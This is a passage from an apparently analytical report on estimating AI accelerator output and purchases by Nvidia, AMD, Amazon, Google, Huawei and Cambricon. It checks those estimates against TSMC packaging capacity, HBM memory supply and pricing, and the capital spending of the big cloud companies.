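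Amazon's figure is a running total, so its split by date still depends on analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis estimated that Amazon's suppliers made about four times as many Trainium2 chips in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI uses that ratio to assign about 300,000 chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half.

The evidence for older Amazon chips is worse. Estimates for 2024 range from about 200,000, based on a SemiAnalysis chart, to about 1 million, based on a figure from the research firm Omdia. But these chips are about 30% as fast as Trainium2, so even the higher number would make them less than a fifth of Amazon's total computing power. The bigger gap in 2026 is Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Amazon said in February that customers were running production work on it but gave no volume, and Epoch AI's model excludes it. Morgan Stanley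 had forecast a year earlier that TSMC would produce 180,000 of them in 2025.

### AMD's Instinct chips

AMD sells its Instinct AI chips on the open market, so the method used for Nvidia applies. But AMD's data-center revenue also includes EPYC server CPUs, and the company doesn't regularly publish the split. It did disclose that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion in total data-center revenue, and that quarterly MI300 revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI uses judgment to estimate the other quarters.

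Epoch AI estimates that AMD's Instinct AI chips fell from about half of the company's data-center revenue in late 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, when US export rules blocked a version for China and the new MI325X sold poorly. Data-center revenue that quarter was $3.24 billion, which implies about $1 billion from AI chips. Using the late-2024 share would overestimate this at $1.6 billion.

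Epoch AI gives two estimates of AMD's Instinct revenue for the third quarter of 2025, $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion and $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, which shows how imprecise the evidence is. Most of the revenue came from the new MI350 series, at $22,000 to $30,000 a chip. If all of it did, the first range implies 57,000 to 109,000 chips. Any MI325X sales would raise the count, since those chips sold for $10,000 to $20,000.

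AMD's count for 2024 also includes chips that added little to the computing power available to AI developers. Epoch AI's dataset has about 43,500 MI300A chips in the third quarter of that year, nearly a third of AMD's total. Most went to El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, and AMD designed the MI300A more for scientific computing than for AI.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips and the hardest of these companies to count. It isn't publicly listed, and its published accounts don't separate its Ascend AI chips from its other products, so Epoch AI compares estimates for 2025 from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The last column below converts them to H100e using Epoch AI's average ratings, about 0.35 for the older Ascend 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

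| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | About 560,000 H100e |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | About 390,000 H100e |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given | At least 230,000 H100e |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 70,000 to 150,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | About 530,000 H100e |

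The US government's figure is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's, possibly because the two count different things. Huawei had imported processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad before export controls tightened, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, its figure is a better guide to what Huawei can keep producing than to how many chips Chinese companies received in 2025.

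Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's work because it is more detailed, and gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval looks too narrow, since Bernstein's numbers fall outside it. The quarterly figures are even less reliable. The 132,000 H100e shown for Huawei in the fourth quarter of 2025 is almost exactly a quarter of the annual estimate, so it doesn't show whether output was rising. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its production of the 910C in 2026, which would mean about 600,000 chips. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, Huawei had already passed that level in 2025.

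Cambricon is much easier to count because it reports units. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, including small, cheap ones for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI subtracts the small chips, estimating their number from their revenue. It estimates that they sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024, and dividing their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan by that price gives about 7,200 chips. The remaining 110,000 or so were the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. The 471 yuan estimate is uncertain because it assumes that every chip Cambricon produced in 2024 was a Siyuan 590, but an error there can't matter much, since the total would be only 7% higher even if there were no small chips.

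Cambricon's figures also allow a rare test of the revenue method. Dividing AI chip revenue by units gives an average price of about 46,600 yuan in 2024 and 58,800 yuan ($8,500) in 2025. One customer, thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of revenue in 2024 and probably got a discount. An analyst who knew only the 2025 revenue and the 2024 price would have estimated 2025 sales at 139,000 chips, 26% too many.

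Cambricon has the best data of the Chinese companies, but it is small. At about 0.26 H100e per chip, its 2025 sales came to less than 30,000 H100e, around 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690.

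## Checking chip counts against packaging and memory supply

Unlike Cambricon, most chip designers don't report units, so analysts estimate chip counts from revenue and check whether factories could have made that many. Advanced packaging and HBM have usually limited production. If a count requires more of either than existed, the count is too high or the supply estimate is too low. A count that passes could still be wrong, and the test can't detect one that is too low.

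### From wafers and gigabytes to chips

Each HBM stack has eight or more dies connected by vertical wiring. The stack has to sit right beside the processor because the two exchange data over thousands of connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC's main advanced packaging process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that holds the wiring between them. The interposers start out on round 300-millimeter wafers, so analysts state packaging capacity in wafers per month.

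The two limits are:

- Packaging: wafers per month × months × packages per wafer × yield (the share of packages that work).
- Memory: total memory supplied ÷ memory per chip, less the memory lost in failed packages.

TSMC doesn't publish the number of packages per wafer. Epoch AI estimates it from the area of the processor dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each stack. A Blackwell chip has eight stacks and two processor dies, each close to 26 by 33 mm, the largest area that chipmaking machines normally print at once. With four stacks on either side of the dies, the package covers about 55 by 52 mm. A regular grid fits only 16 of these packages on a wafer, compared with the 24 obtained by dividing the wafer's area by the package's, because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle. The same method gives about 30 for the smaller H100.

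### An example from late 2025

For packaging capacity, Epoch AI relies on industry reports of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Drawing a straight line between the midpoints gives an average of about 67,000 wafers a month for October to December 2025, or 202,000 for the quarter.

The next input is Nvidia's share, which Epoch AI puts at 59% for 2025. Epoch AI derives that figure from its own chip counts, so using it to test those counts would be circular. JP Morgan separately estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, about 55% of Epoch AI's total for that year. At 55%, Nvidia would have had 111,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95 to 99% for older versions of CoWoS and a little less for the version that Blackwell uses. With a yield of 95%, the limit is 111,000 × 16 × 0.95, or about 1.7 million chips.

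For memory, Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales came to $11.2 billion that quarter. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68% by value for the year, which would make Nvidia's part of the quarter's sales $7.6 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, that buys 508 million gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so that is enough for about 1.76 million chips, or 1.7 million after the same 5% packaging loss.

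The two limits match partly by luck, because the memory limit depends on the assumed price. At $10 a gigabyte it would be 2.5 million chips, and at $20 it would be 1.3 million. The packaging limit is firmer, though it would fall by an eighth if the package were slightly larger and only 14 fit on a wafer.

Nvidia's compute revenue was about $50 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Deducting 3% for software and cloud income and dividing by an average price of $41,000 gives about 1.2 million chips, which is well within both the packaging and memory limits. HSBC's low price for the GB200, under $30,000 after networking, would give just over 1.6 million, which is also within both limits. The supply check therefore can't resolve the disagreement between HSBC and SemiAnalysis over Blackwell prices, though it would rule out a count of 3 million.

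### Matching components to sales

Nvidia was growing fast and building up stock, and many of the chips that TSMC packaged for it in late 2025 were not sold until the following quarter or later. The gap of half a million chips between the count and the limits therefore doesn't mean that capacity sat idle.

Epoch AI corrects for this in a dataset that compares component use with supply in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It assumes that a chip enters packaging, and uses up its memory, about eight weeks before its sale. Since sales are spread over the quarter, it assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory to the previous quarter and one third to the quarter of sale. Processor dies come out of the factory earlier, about ten weeks before the sale, so 77% of them go into the previous quarter. (Any delay between the sale and the chip's first use is a separate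 matter.)

Chip counts also need to be corrected for inventory, because unsold chips have used up components without producing revenue. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accountants value inventory at production cost, so dividing that value by a sale price badly undercounts the chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost of $3,480 each, those chips account for $2.4 billion of the finished goods. Dividing $2.4 billion by a sale price of around $26,000 would give only about 95,000 chips.

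Some evidence suggests that these production costs are about right. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the US restricted their export in April 2025. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported independently. Google's and Amazon's production is harder to estimate because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI extrapolates it and thinks the result probably understates what the two companies used.

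For processor wafers, Epoch AI starts with TSMC's revenue by manufacturing process. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $20,000 a wafer, that is 400,000 wafers, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. Epoch AI then divides by TSMC's share of the world's advanced capacity, about 90%, to get a global total of 445,000.

The memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates a company's HBM revenue from what it does disclose, then divides by that company's market share to get the size of the whole market. Micron, for example, said its HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in its quarter to August 2025. If Micron had 21% of the market, the whole market was worth about $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's figure for that summer. The market shares come from another research firm, Counterpoint, and any error in them carries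 over into the total.

By this method, the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and 90% of the world's HBM, but only 10% of its advanced processor wafers. Packaging was the tighter limit at first, with 99% of capacity in use in the first quarter. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the figure fell to around 85%. HBM use rose, reaching 97% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI is more confident in the annual totals than in any one quarter, because a small change in the assumed lag can push a quarter's estimated demand above its supply.

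In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four designers accounted for only 64% of HBM supply, which left about $2.65 billion unexplained. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone, just before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so at least half of the remainder was probably stockpiling by Chinese companies.

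### How analysts divide up the supply

The table compares Epoch AI's 2025 estimates with the outside figures it cites, from JP Morgan, TrendForce and Global Semi Research. Amazon's packaging figure is the 87% minus the other three.

| Designer | CoWoS wafers, Epoch AI | CoWoS wafers, others | HBM by value, Epoch AI | HBM by value, TrendForce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 (59%) | No 2025 figure | 69% | 68% |
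| Google | 81,000 (13%) | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 (JP Morgan) | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 55,000 (9%) | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | About 47,000 (7%) | No 2025 figure | 6% | 8% |

The estimates agree best on Nvidia. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 wafers, within 3% of JP Morgan's 192,000. The largest gap is for Google, where JP Morgan's figure covers everything that Broadcom packages and so may include chips for Meta. That gap was especially wide in 2024, when JP Morgan estimated 70,000 wafers and Epoch AI 51,000. If many of the extra wafers held TPUs, Epoch AI's TPU count is too low. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because JP Morgan hasn't published its method.

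Comparable figures for 2026 are scarce. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cites supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging in September, while Amazon's chip unit was getting more 3-nanometer capacity. Applying the 2025 shares to 2026 is therefore a guess, and it probably overstates Nvidia's share.

### TSMC's capacity in 2026

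Forecasts of packaging capacity at the end of 2026 have risen a lot. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's range is 90,000 to 110,000. Morgan Stanley later estimated 120,000 to 130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. Mizuho raised its figure from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) cites DigiTimes figures of 70,000 for 2025 and over 130,000 for the end of 2026, against an original plan of 110,000.

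These numbers can be used to check the earlier estimate that Nvidia sold 1.6 to 2.1 million chips in the quarter to October 25, 2026. If chips are packaged eight weeks before they are sold, TSMC would have packaged these from June to August. Linear interpolation between monthly capacities of 70,000 and 130,000 wafers gives about 315,000 wafers for those three months, and Nvidia's 55% share is 173,000. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) supports a yield of 98%. Rubin packages are probably larger than Blackwell's. If 12 Rubin packages fit on a wafer and Nvidia sold 335,000 of them, the high end of the earlier range, packaging would limit Nvidia to about 2.6 million chips of all types. With Epoch AI's lower capacity range, the limit is about 2.15 million, so if Nvidia's sales were at the top of the revenue-based range, it would have had almost no chips left to add to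 its stock.

Both limits leave out packaging by companies other than TSMC. TrendForce (2026) cites investors' estimates that outside packaging firms would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000. The same investors expected the shortfall in CoWoS supply to narrow from about 20% of demand in June to 10% by the end of the year. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

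Chen (2026) relays market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. 东方财富网 reports a more optimistic version of 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year, although AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so orders placed after the spring of 2027 would add little that year. TrendForce notes that TSMC itself has given only a growth rate of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027.

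More wafers won't bring proportionally more chips, because packages are growing. In October, Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area its machines can print at once, and was developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Blackwell's package is a little over three times that area. 张's *台积电法说会* contains a Chinese translation of the call, including plans for 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. TSMC kept its 2026 capex budget at $60 billion to $64 billion while raising its revenue growth forecast to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

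Processor wafers may now be a limit as well. According to the September report, 3-nanometer capacity is in short supply, as is CoWoS. TSMC's revenue for July to September was $46.7 billion, and 3-nanometer chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers were still about 85% of total revenue, as in late 2025, 3-nanometer revenue was roughly $13 billion, or 655,000 wafers at $20,000 each. This would be over 60% more wafers than in the fourth quarter of 2025, but TSMC also uses the process for phone chips, and any price increase would lower the count.

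### What "sold out" means

All three memory makers reported results between late September and the end of October 2026, and all three described supply as committed well ahead. In the most striking claim, SK Hynix executives said that DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers, also used in HBM stacks) and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, but that includes volumes still under negotiation. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the signed agreements are with 14 customers and cover more than 50% of capacity for 2027 and 2028.

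Samsung has sold all of its 2027 HBM at its target prices, and it has long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Micron's customers have committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output (鲍, *美光电话会*). Micron has signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, which require customers to pay even if they don't take the goods, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

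Deposits that large are good evidence that the factories will run full, so an analyst can reasonably treat capacity as output. But they give little evidence of how many AI chips will result. Samsung's contracts, for example, also cover makers of phones, cars and network equipment. Micron's agreements represent about $150 billion of future revenue, but no one can convert that into gigabytes without knowing the prices. A quarter of the expected revenue depends on prices the parties will negotiate periodically, and most of the rest has a floor and a ceiling.

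SK Hynix also said that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. That figure may overstate demand, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. They also have a reason to ask Samsung and Micron, so adding up requests across suppliers would count the same demand several times.

Memory supply can also change. SK Hynix expects its DRAM shipments to rise by around 25% in the fourth quarter alone, and its new M15X plant should reach full capacity by the end of the year. After that, it plans to put up factory buildings early but open their clean rooms in stages, depending on demand (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Micron's next Idaho factory should produce its first wafers in mid-2027, though the company warns that new factories usually take several more quarters to add much supply. Samsung says that future HBM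 generations will need larger dies, so each wafer will produce fewer of them.

Chip designers can also make more chips from the same memory supply by using less memory in each one. Some are moving from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of 8. If the dies had the same capacity, each AI chip would use a third less memory, and a given supply would be enough for 50% more chips. The newer dies hold more, which offsets much of the saving, but an analyst who divides 2027 memory supply by today's memory per chip may still underestimate how many chips can be made.

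### When prices rise faster than output

Memory makers' revenue has become a poor guide to how much memory they ship. SK Hynix's revenue rose 32% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 104.6 trillion won. Its DRAM shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 10%, while the average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties. (A stronger won reduced the total.)

Over a full year, memory revenue can grow much faster than shipments. Micron's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in early September was about 3.6 times the previous year's, according to figures in 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by only around 25% in calendar 2026. If its own volumes grew at that pace, its average price nearly tripled. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the company's 87% gross margin to rising prices. Xinhua's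 *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter. That 72% margin also points to higher prices.

An analyst who misses a rise in memory prices will overestimate how many chips the memory supply allows. At $15 a gigabyte, the $11.2 billion of HBM sold in late 2025 would be enough for about 2.6 million B300s, before packaging losses. If the price rose by half, the same amount of memory would sell for $16.8 billion, and dividing that by the old price would give 3.9 million chips. The same mistake is possible with packaging, since TSMC was considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Some of these increases also raise what cloud companies pay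 for their servers.

Estimating HBM revenue from total DRAM revenue has become riskier. HBM was 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in late 2024, but ordinary DRAM has since become so expensive that it now appears to earn higher margins than HBM. Applying the old 40% to 2026 revenue would probably overstate HBM sales. Market shares have also shifted, and the research firm Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. Reported growth in bits isn't affected by prices, but it covers all DRAM, and none of the three companies regularly discloses how many gigabytes of HBM it ships.

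## Reading the capital spending of the big cloud companies

All five big cloud companies publish their capital spending every quarter, but none lists AI chips separately. Higher memory prices also raise this spending, so it can grow faster than the number of chips it buys. It is still one of the few figures that can link chips to a particular buyer.

Four of the big cloud companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) had combined capital spending of over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a technology investor's running tally. The total is a useful rough guide, but it combines figures that the companies define differently.

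### What each company counts

In its simplest form, capex is the cash a company pays for property and equipment during a quarter. This includes ordinary servers and, at Amazon, warehouses.

The companies' definitions of capex differ most on leases. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit, because the tenant uses the asset for most of its life. They treat an operating lease as ordinary rent. Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease to its capex in the quarter when the lease begins, even though it will pay over many years. Meta adds only the principal it repays each quarter, and Alphabet leaves finance leases out.

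| Company | What the capex figure counts | July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Remarks on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Goods received, plus new finance leases at full value | $45.2 billion ($39.4 billion in cash) | About $170 billion | Growth in fiscal 2027, which ends in June; no figure |
| Alphabet | Cash paid for property and equipment | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | "Increase significantly" |
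| Amazon | Guidance: cash paid. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure: also finance leases | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" |
| Meta | Cash paid, plus principal repaid on finance leases | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | No dollar figure |
| Oracle | Mostly computing equipment; it leases its buildings | About $35 billion for the four quarters to November 2025 | Forecasts by fiscal year | Expects lower capex in fiscal 2029 |

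Microsoft's capital spending figure depends on whether it includes leases and goods not yet paid for. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) gives a total of $45.2 billion for the latest quarter, while *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* (罗, 2026) gives $39.4 billion in cash alone. The growth rates differ even more. Cash capex more than doubled from a year earlier, but Fitzgerald's figures imply that total capex rose by only about 30%, from about $35 billion. At least $15 billion of that $35 billion must have been leases and goods that Microsoft had not yet paid for.

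An accounting change can also alter a company's reported capex when its plans stay the same. On Microsoft's (2026) July earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company would assume that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. A lease is usually classed as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, commonly 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many future leases will be classed as operating leases, which Microsoft's capex excludes. Hood lowered the capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion and said that expectations were otherwise unchanged.

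Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast again in October, to $170 billion, this time because of delays. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, notes that the company had forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the quarter. It spent less, and Hood blamed the shortfall partly on late deliveries of capacity from third parties, so some of that capacity presumably counts as capex through finance leases. Microsoft has therefore taken $20 billion off its 2026 forecast since April, $15 billion of it for accounting reasons and the rest because of delays.

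The big cloud companies have signed very large leases that haven't started yet. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of them on June 30, 2026, mainly for data centers, with start dates running to fiscal 2033, according to *Microsoft*, a newsletter post by techstock01 that cites the annual report. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not begun. How much of this will ever be counted in capex depends on the type of lease.

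For counting chips, it matters what the landlord supplies. A company that rents an empty building still has to buy the chips, and they appear in its capex. If it rents a data center with the chips already installed, they appear in the capex of the landlord, often a neocloud, and an analyst who looks only at the tenant will miss them. (If the contract counts as a finance lease, they could appear in both.)

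Joint ventures can also move construction off a company's books. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will lease the Louisiana buildings from 2029 and the Texas buildings from 2028. Its share of the cost is about $8 billion, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even that will appear in Meta's capex.

Oracle goes furthest in this direction. It has said that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment for its data centers, and that it pays for the land, buildings and power through leases that begin when the sites are finished. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so an analyst also needs to shift its figures before comparing them with the others. At an investor day on October 28, 2026, Oracle said capex would fall in fiscal 2029,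 which begins in June 2028, and that free cash flow (the cash left after capex) would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028.

#### What the guidance implies

The other four companies' guidance for 2026 capital spending totals $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Subtracting what each company spent in the first three quarters gives its implied spending for the fourth. For Alphabet, this is $63 billion to $73 billion, at least 23% more than in the third quarter. Meta would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion, an increase of 41% to 70% over the third quarter, which looks ambitious.

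Amazon, by contrast, may be on course to spend more than it forecast. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from Fitzgerald's nine-month total leaves roughly $180 billion for Amazon. To stay within its guidance, it could spend only about $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about half of what it spent in the third. Part of the gap may be because Fitzgerald includes finance leases and the guidance doesn't.

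None of the four companies has given a dollar figure for capital spending in calendar 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Funding that will be harder than in earlier years, since free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

### From capex to chips

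To estimate chip purchases from capital spending, an analyst first separates short-lived assets from long-lived ones. Short-lived assets are mainly servers and the chips in them, which companies typically write off over about six years. Long-lived assets are mainly buildings and their power and cooling systems.

About three quarters of Microsoft's capex in the September quarter went to short-lived assets, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). That is about $34 billion. Alphabet said servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, which accounted for the "vast majority" of its capex. It therefore spent a little under $33 billion on servers and networking.

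In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet planned to put around 60% of its spending into servers and 40% into data centers and networking equipment. By October, networking was grouped with servers instead, and their combined share was 65%. The rise from 60% to 65% could come entirely from that change in grouping.

No hyperscaler discloses how much of its short-lived spending is for AI, so the next step is to estimate that share. Hood said in July that the money was going to both CPUs and GPUs because customers were using AI and non-AI infrastructure together, so 100% would be too high. Suppose the AI share of Microsoft's $34 billion was between 70% and 90%, and that 75% to 90% of the AI spending went to Nvidia, with the rest going to AMD, Microsoft's own Maia chips and other suppliers. Microsoft's Nvidia purchases would then be between $18 billion and $27 billion.

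Those ranges are only illustrative, but another estimate falls inside the result. Epoch AI put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at about 21% for most of 2025. Applied to the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter, that is $22.6 billion. (Nvidia's quarter ended almost a month after Microsoft's, and Microsoft's share may have changed since.)

#### The chip share of a data center

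If a company doesn't split its capex by type of asset, an analyst can start from the typical cost breakdown of an AI data center. ARPU's *Where is the AI Money Actually Going?* cites a breakdown by the investment firm Bridgewater in which chips take about 56% of AI infrastructure spending, networking and server racks 12%, and power and cooling 18%. On those figures, a complete $10 billion data center would contain about $5.6 billion of chips.

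Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a similar number, 60%, but that is servers' share of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center, including construction, electricity, maintenance and other running costs. The figure also spreads the cost of each asset over its life. In the underlying model, each dollar spent on servers counts as 24 cents of cost a year, because servers wear out quickly, while each dollar spent on the building counts as 13 cents.

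The model still allows a rough estimate of servers' share of the upfront cost. Epoch AI puts the total annual cost of one gigawatt at $8.5 billion, including $5.1 billion for servers. Dividing the server figure by 0.24 gives about $21 billion of servers upfront. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year based on the model's inputs, which leaves $2.8 billion for everything else. That would correspond to about $12 billion upfront if it were all networking, with the same 24-cent factor as servers, or almost $22 billion if it were all buildings. Servers would then be 50% to 65% of the upfront cost, or somewhat more after subtracting labor, maintenance and taxes from the $2.8 billion.

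This fits Bridgewater's 56%, though a server contains more than its AI chips. Both figures describe a complete project, but a company's capex in any one year may include buildings that stay empty until the next year, or chips for buildings it paid for the year before.

### Meta in 2025

Epoch AI used capital spending mainly to check estimates it obtained in other ways, and its work on Meta shows the method's value and limits. Estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI had no similar estimates for 2025, so it had to decide whether to keep using 11%.

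The table compares the two years. It uses Nvidia's fiscal years, which run about a month behind the calendar.

| | 2024 | 2025, at 11% | 2025, at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-center revenue | $115 billion | $194 billion | $194 billion |
| Meta's implied Nvidia purchases | $12.7 billion | $21.3 billion | $25.2 billion |
| Meta's capex | $39 billion | $72 billion | $72 billion |
| Nvidia's share of Meta's capex | 32% | 30% | 35% |

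If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, its purchases from Nvidia would have grown by about 69%, the same rate as that revenue. But Meta's capex grew by about 84%, so the fraction of it going to Nvidia would have fallen. Epoch AI thought this was probably wrong, because AI seemed to be driving the growth in Meta's spending. Keeping the fraction steady required a share of about 12%. Epoch AI chose roughly 13%, which makes the fraction rise slightly.

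The argument is reasonable but far from conclusive. Meta could have spent a rising share of its budget on Nvidia chips, but it could also have been putting up buildings faster than it filled them, which would lower that share. Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex. Its central estimate for Meta in 2025 was about 11%, the same figure that the other check had suggested was too low. For Microsoft, the model gave about 18%, compared with the 21% that Epoch AI adopted. Capex can rule out a share of 5% or 25% for Meta but can't distinguish 11% from 13%.

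Meta's $25.2 billion can be converted into a number of chips using the same steps as for Nvidia as a whole. Networking was about 16% of Nvidia's data-center revenue that year, so removing it leaves about $21.2 billion. Removing another 3% for software and cloud income leaves $20.5 billion. Most of Nvidia's sales in 2025 were of Blackwell chips, so an average price of $35,000 to $40,000 is plausible, which gives about 510,000 to 590,000 chips. If Meta's share were 11%, the range would be roughly 430,000 to 500,000.

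### Why Google and Amazon are harder

The check works for Meta and Microsoft because both relied mainly on Nvidia for their AI computing in 2025. They were also AMD's two largest customers for AI chips, but AMD was much smaller than Nvidia. Meta had also deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI considers that program relatively minor.

Google spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta. That included $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs, and Epoch AI thinks the full cost of Google's TPU data centers, including buildings, power and networking, was probably several times that. If so, Google had less left than Meta for everything else, which fits analysts' estimates that it bought less from Nvidia. But "several times" could mean $30 billion or $60 billion, a difference of $30 billion in the amount left for Nvidia.

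Google has started selling TPU systems, and companies record chips they intend to resell as inventory, not capex. Alphabet said that building up this inventory reduced its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Estimates of Google's TPU purchases based on capex will miss these chips, while estimates based on Broadcom's revenue will include them. This difference is useful for counting only the chips that Google keeps.

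Amazon's capex includes warehouses and other retail spending, which an analyst has to remove first. Fitzgerald puts the capex of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, at $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 65% of the company's total. Applying Bridgewater's 56% to the full $78.7 billion gives $44 billion of chips, while applying it only to AWS gives about $29 billion. Even the lower number is doubtful, because AWS also buys a lot of equipment for ordinary cloud computing.

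Amazon's Trainium chips also make its capex harder to convert into computing power, because the same spending buys more computing power as Trainium than as Nvidia chips. Amazon pays about what Trainium chips cost to make, plus its design partners' fees, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's margin of about 75%. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 a chip, $1 billion buys 250,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 170,000 H100e. The same amount buys about 27,000 of the first Blackwell chips, or 67,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e each.

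### Spending growth and computing growth

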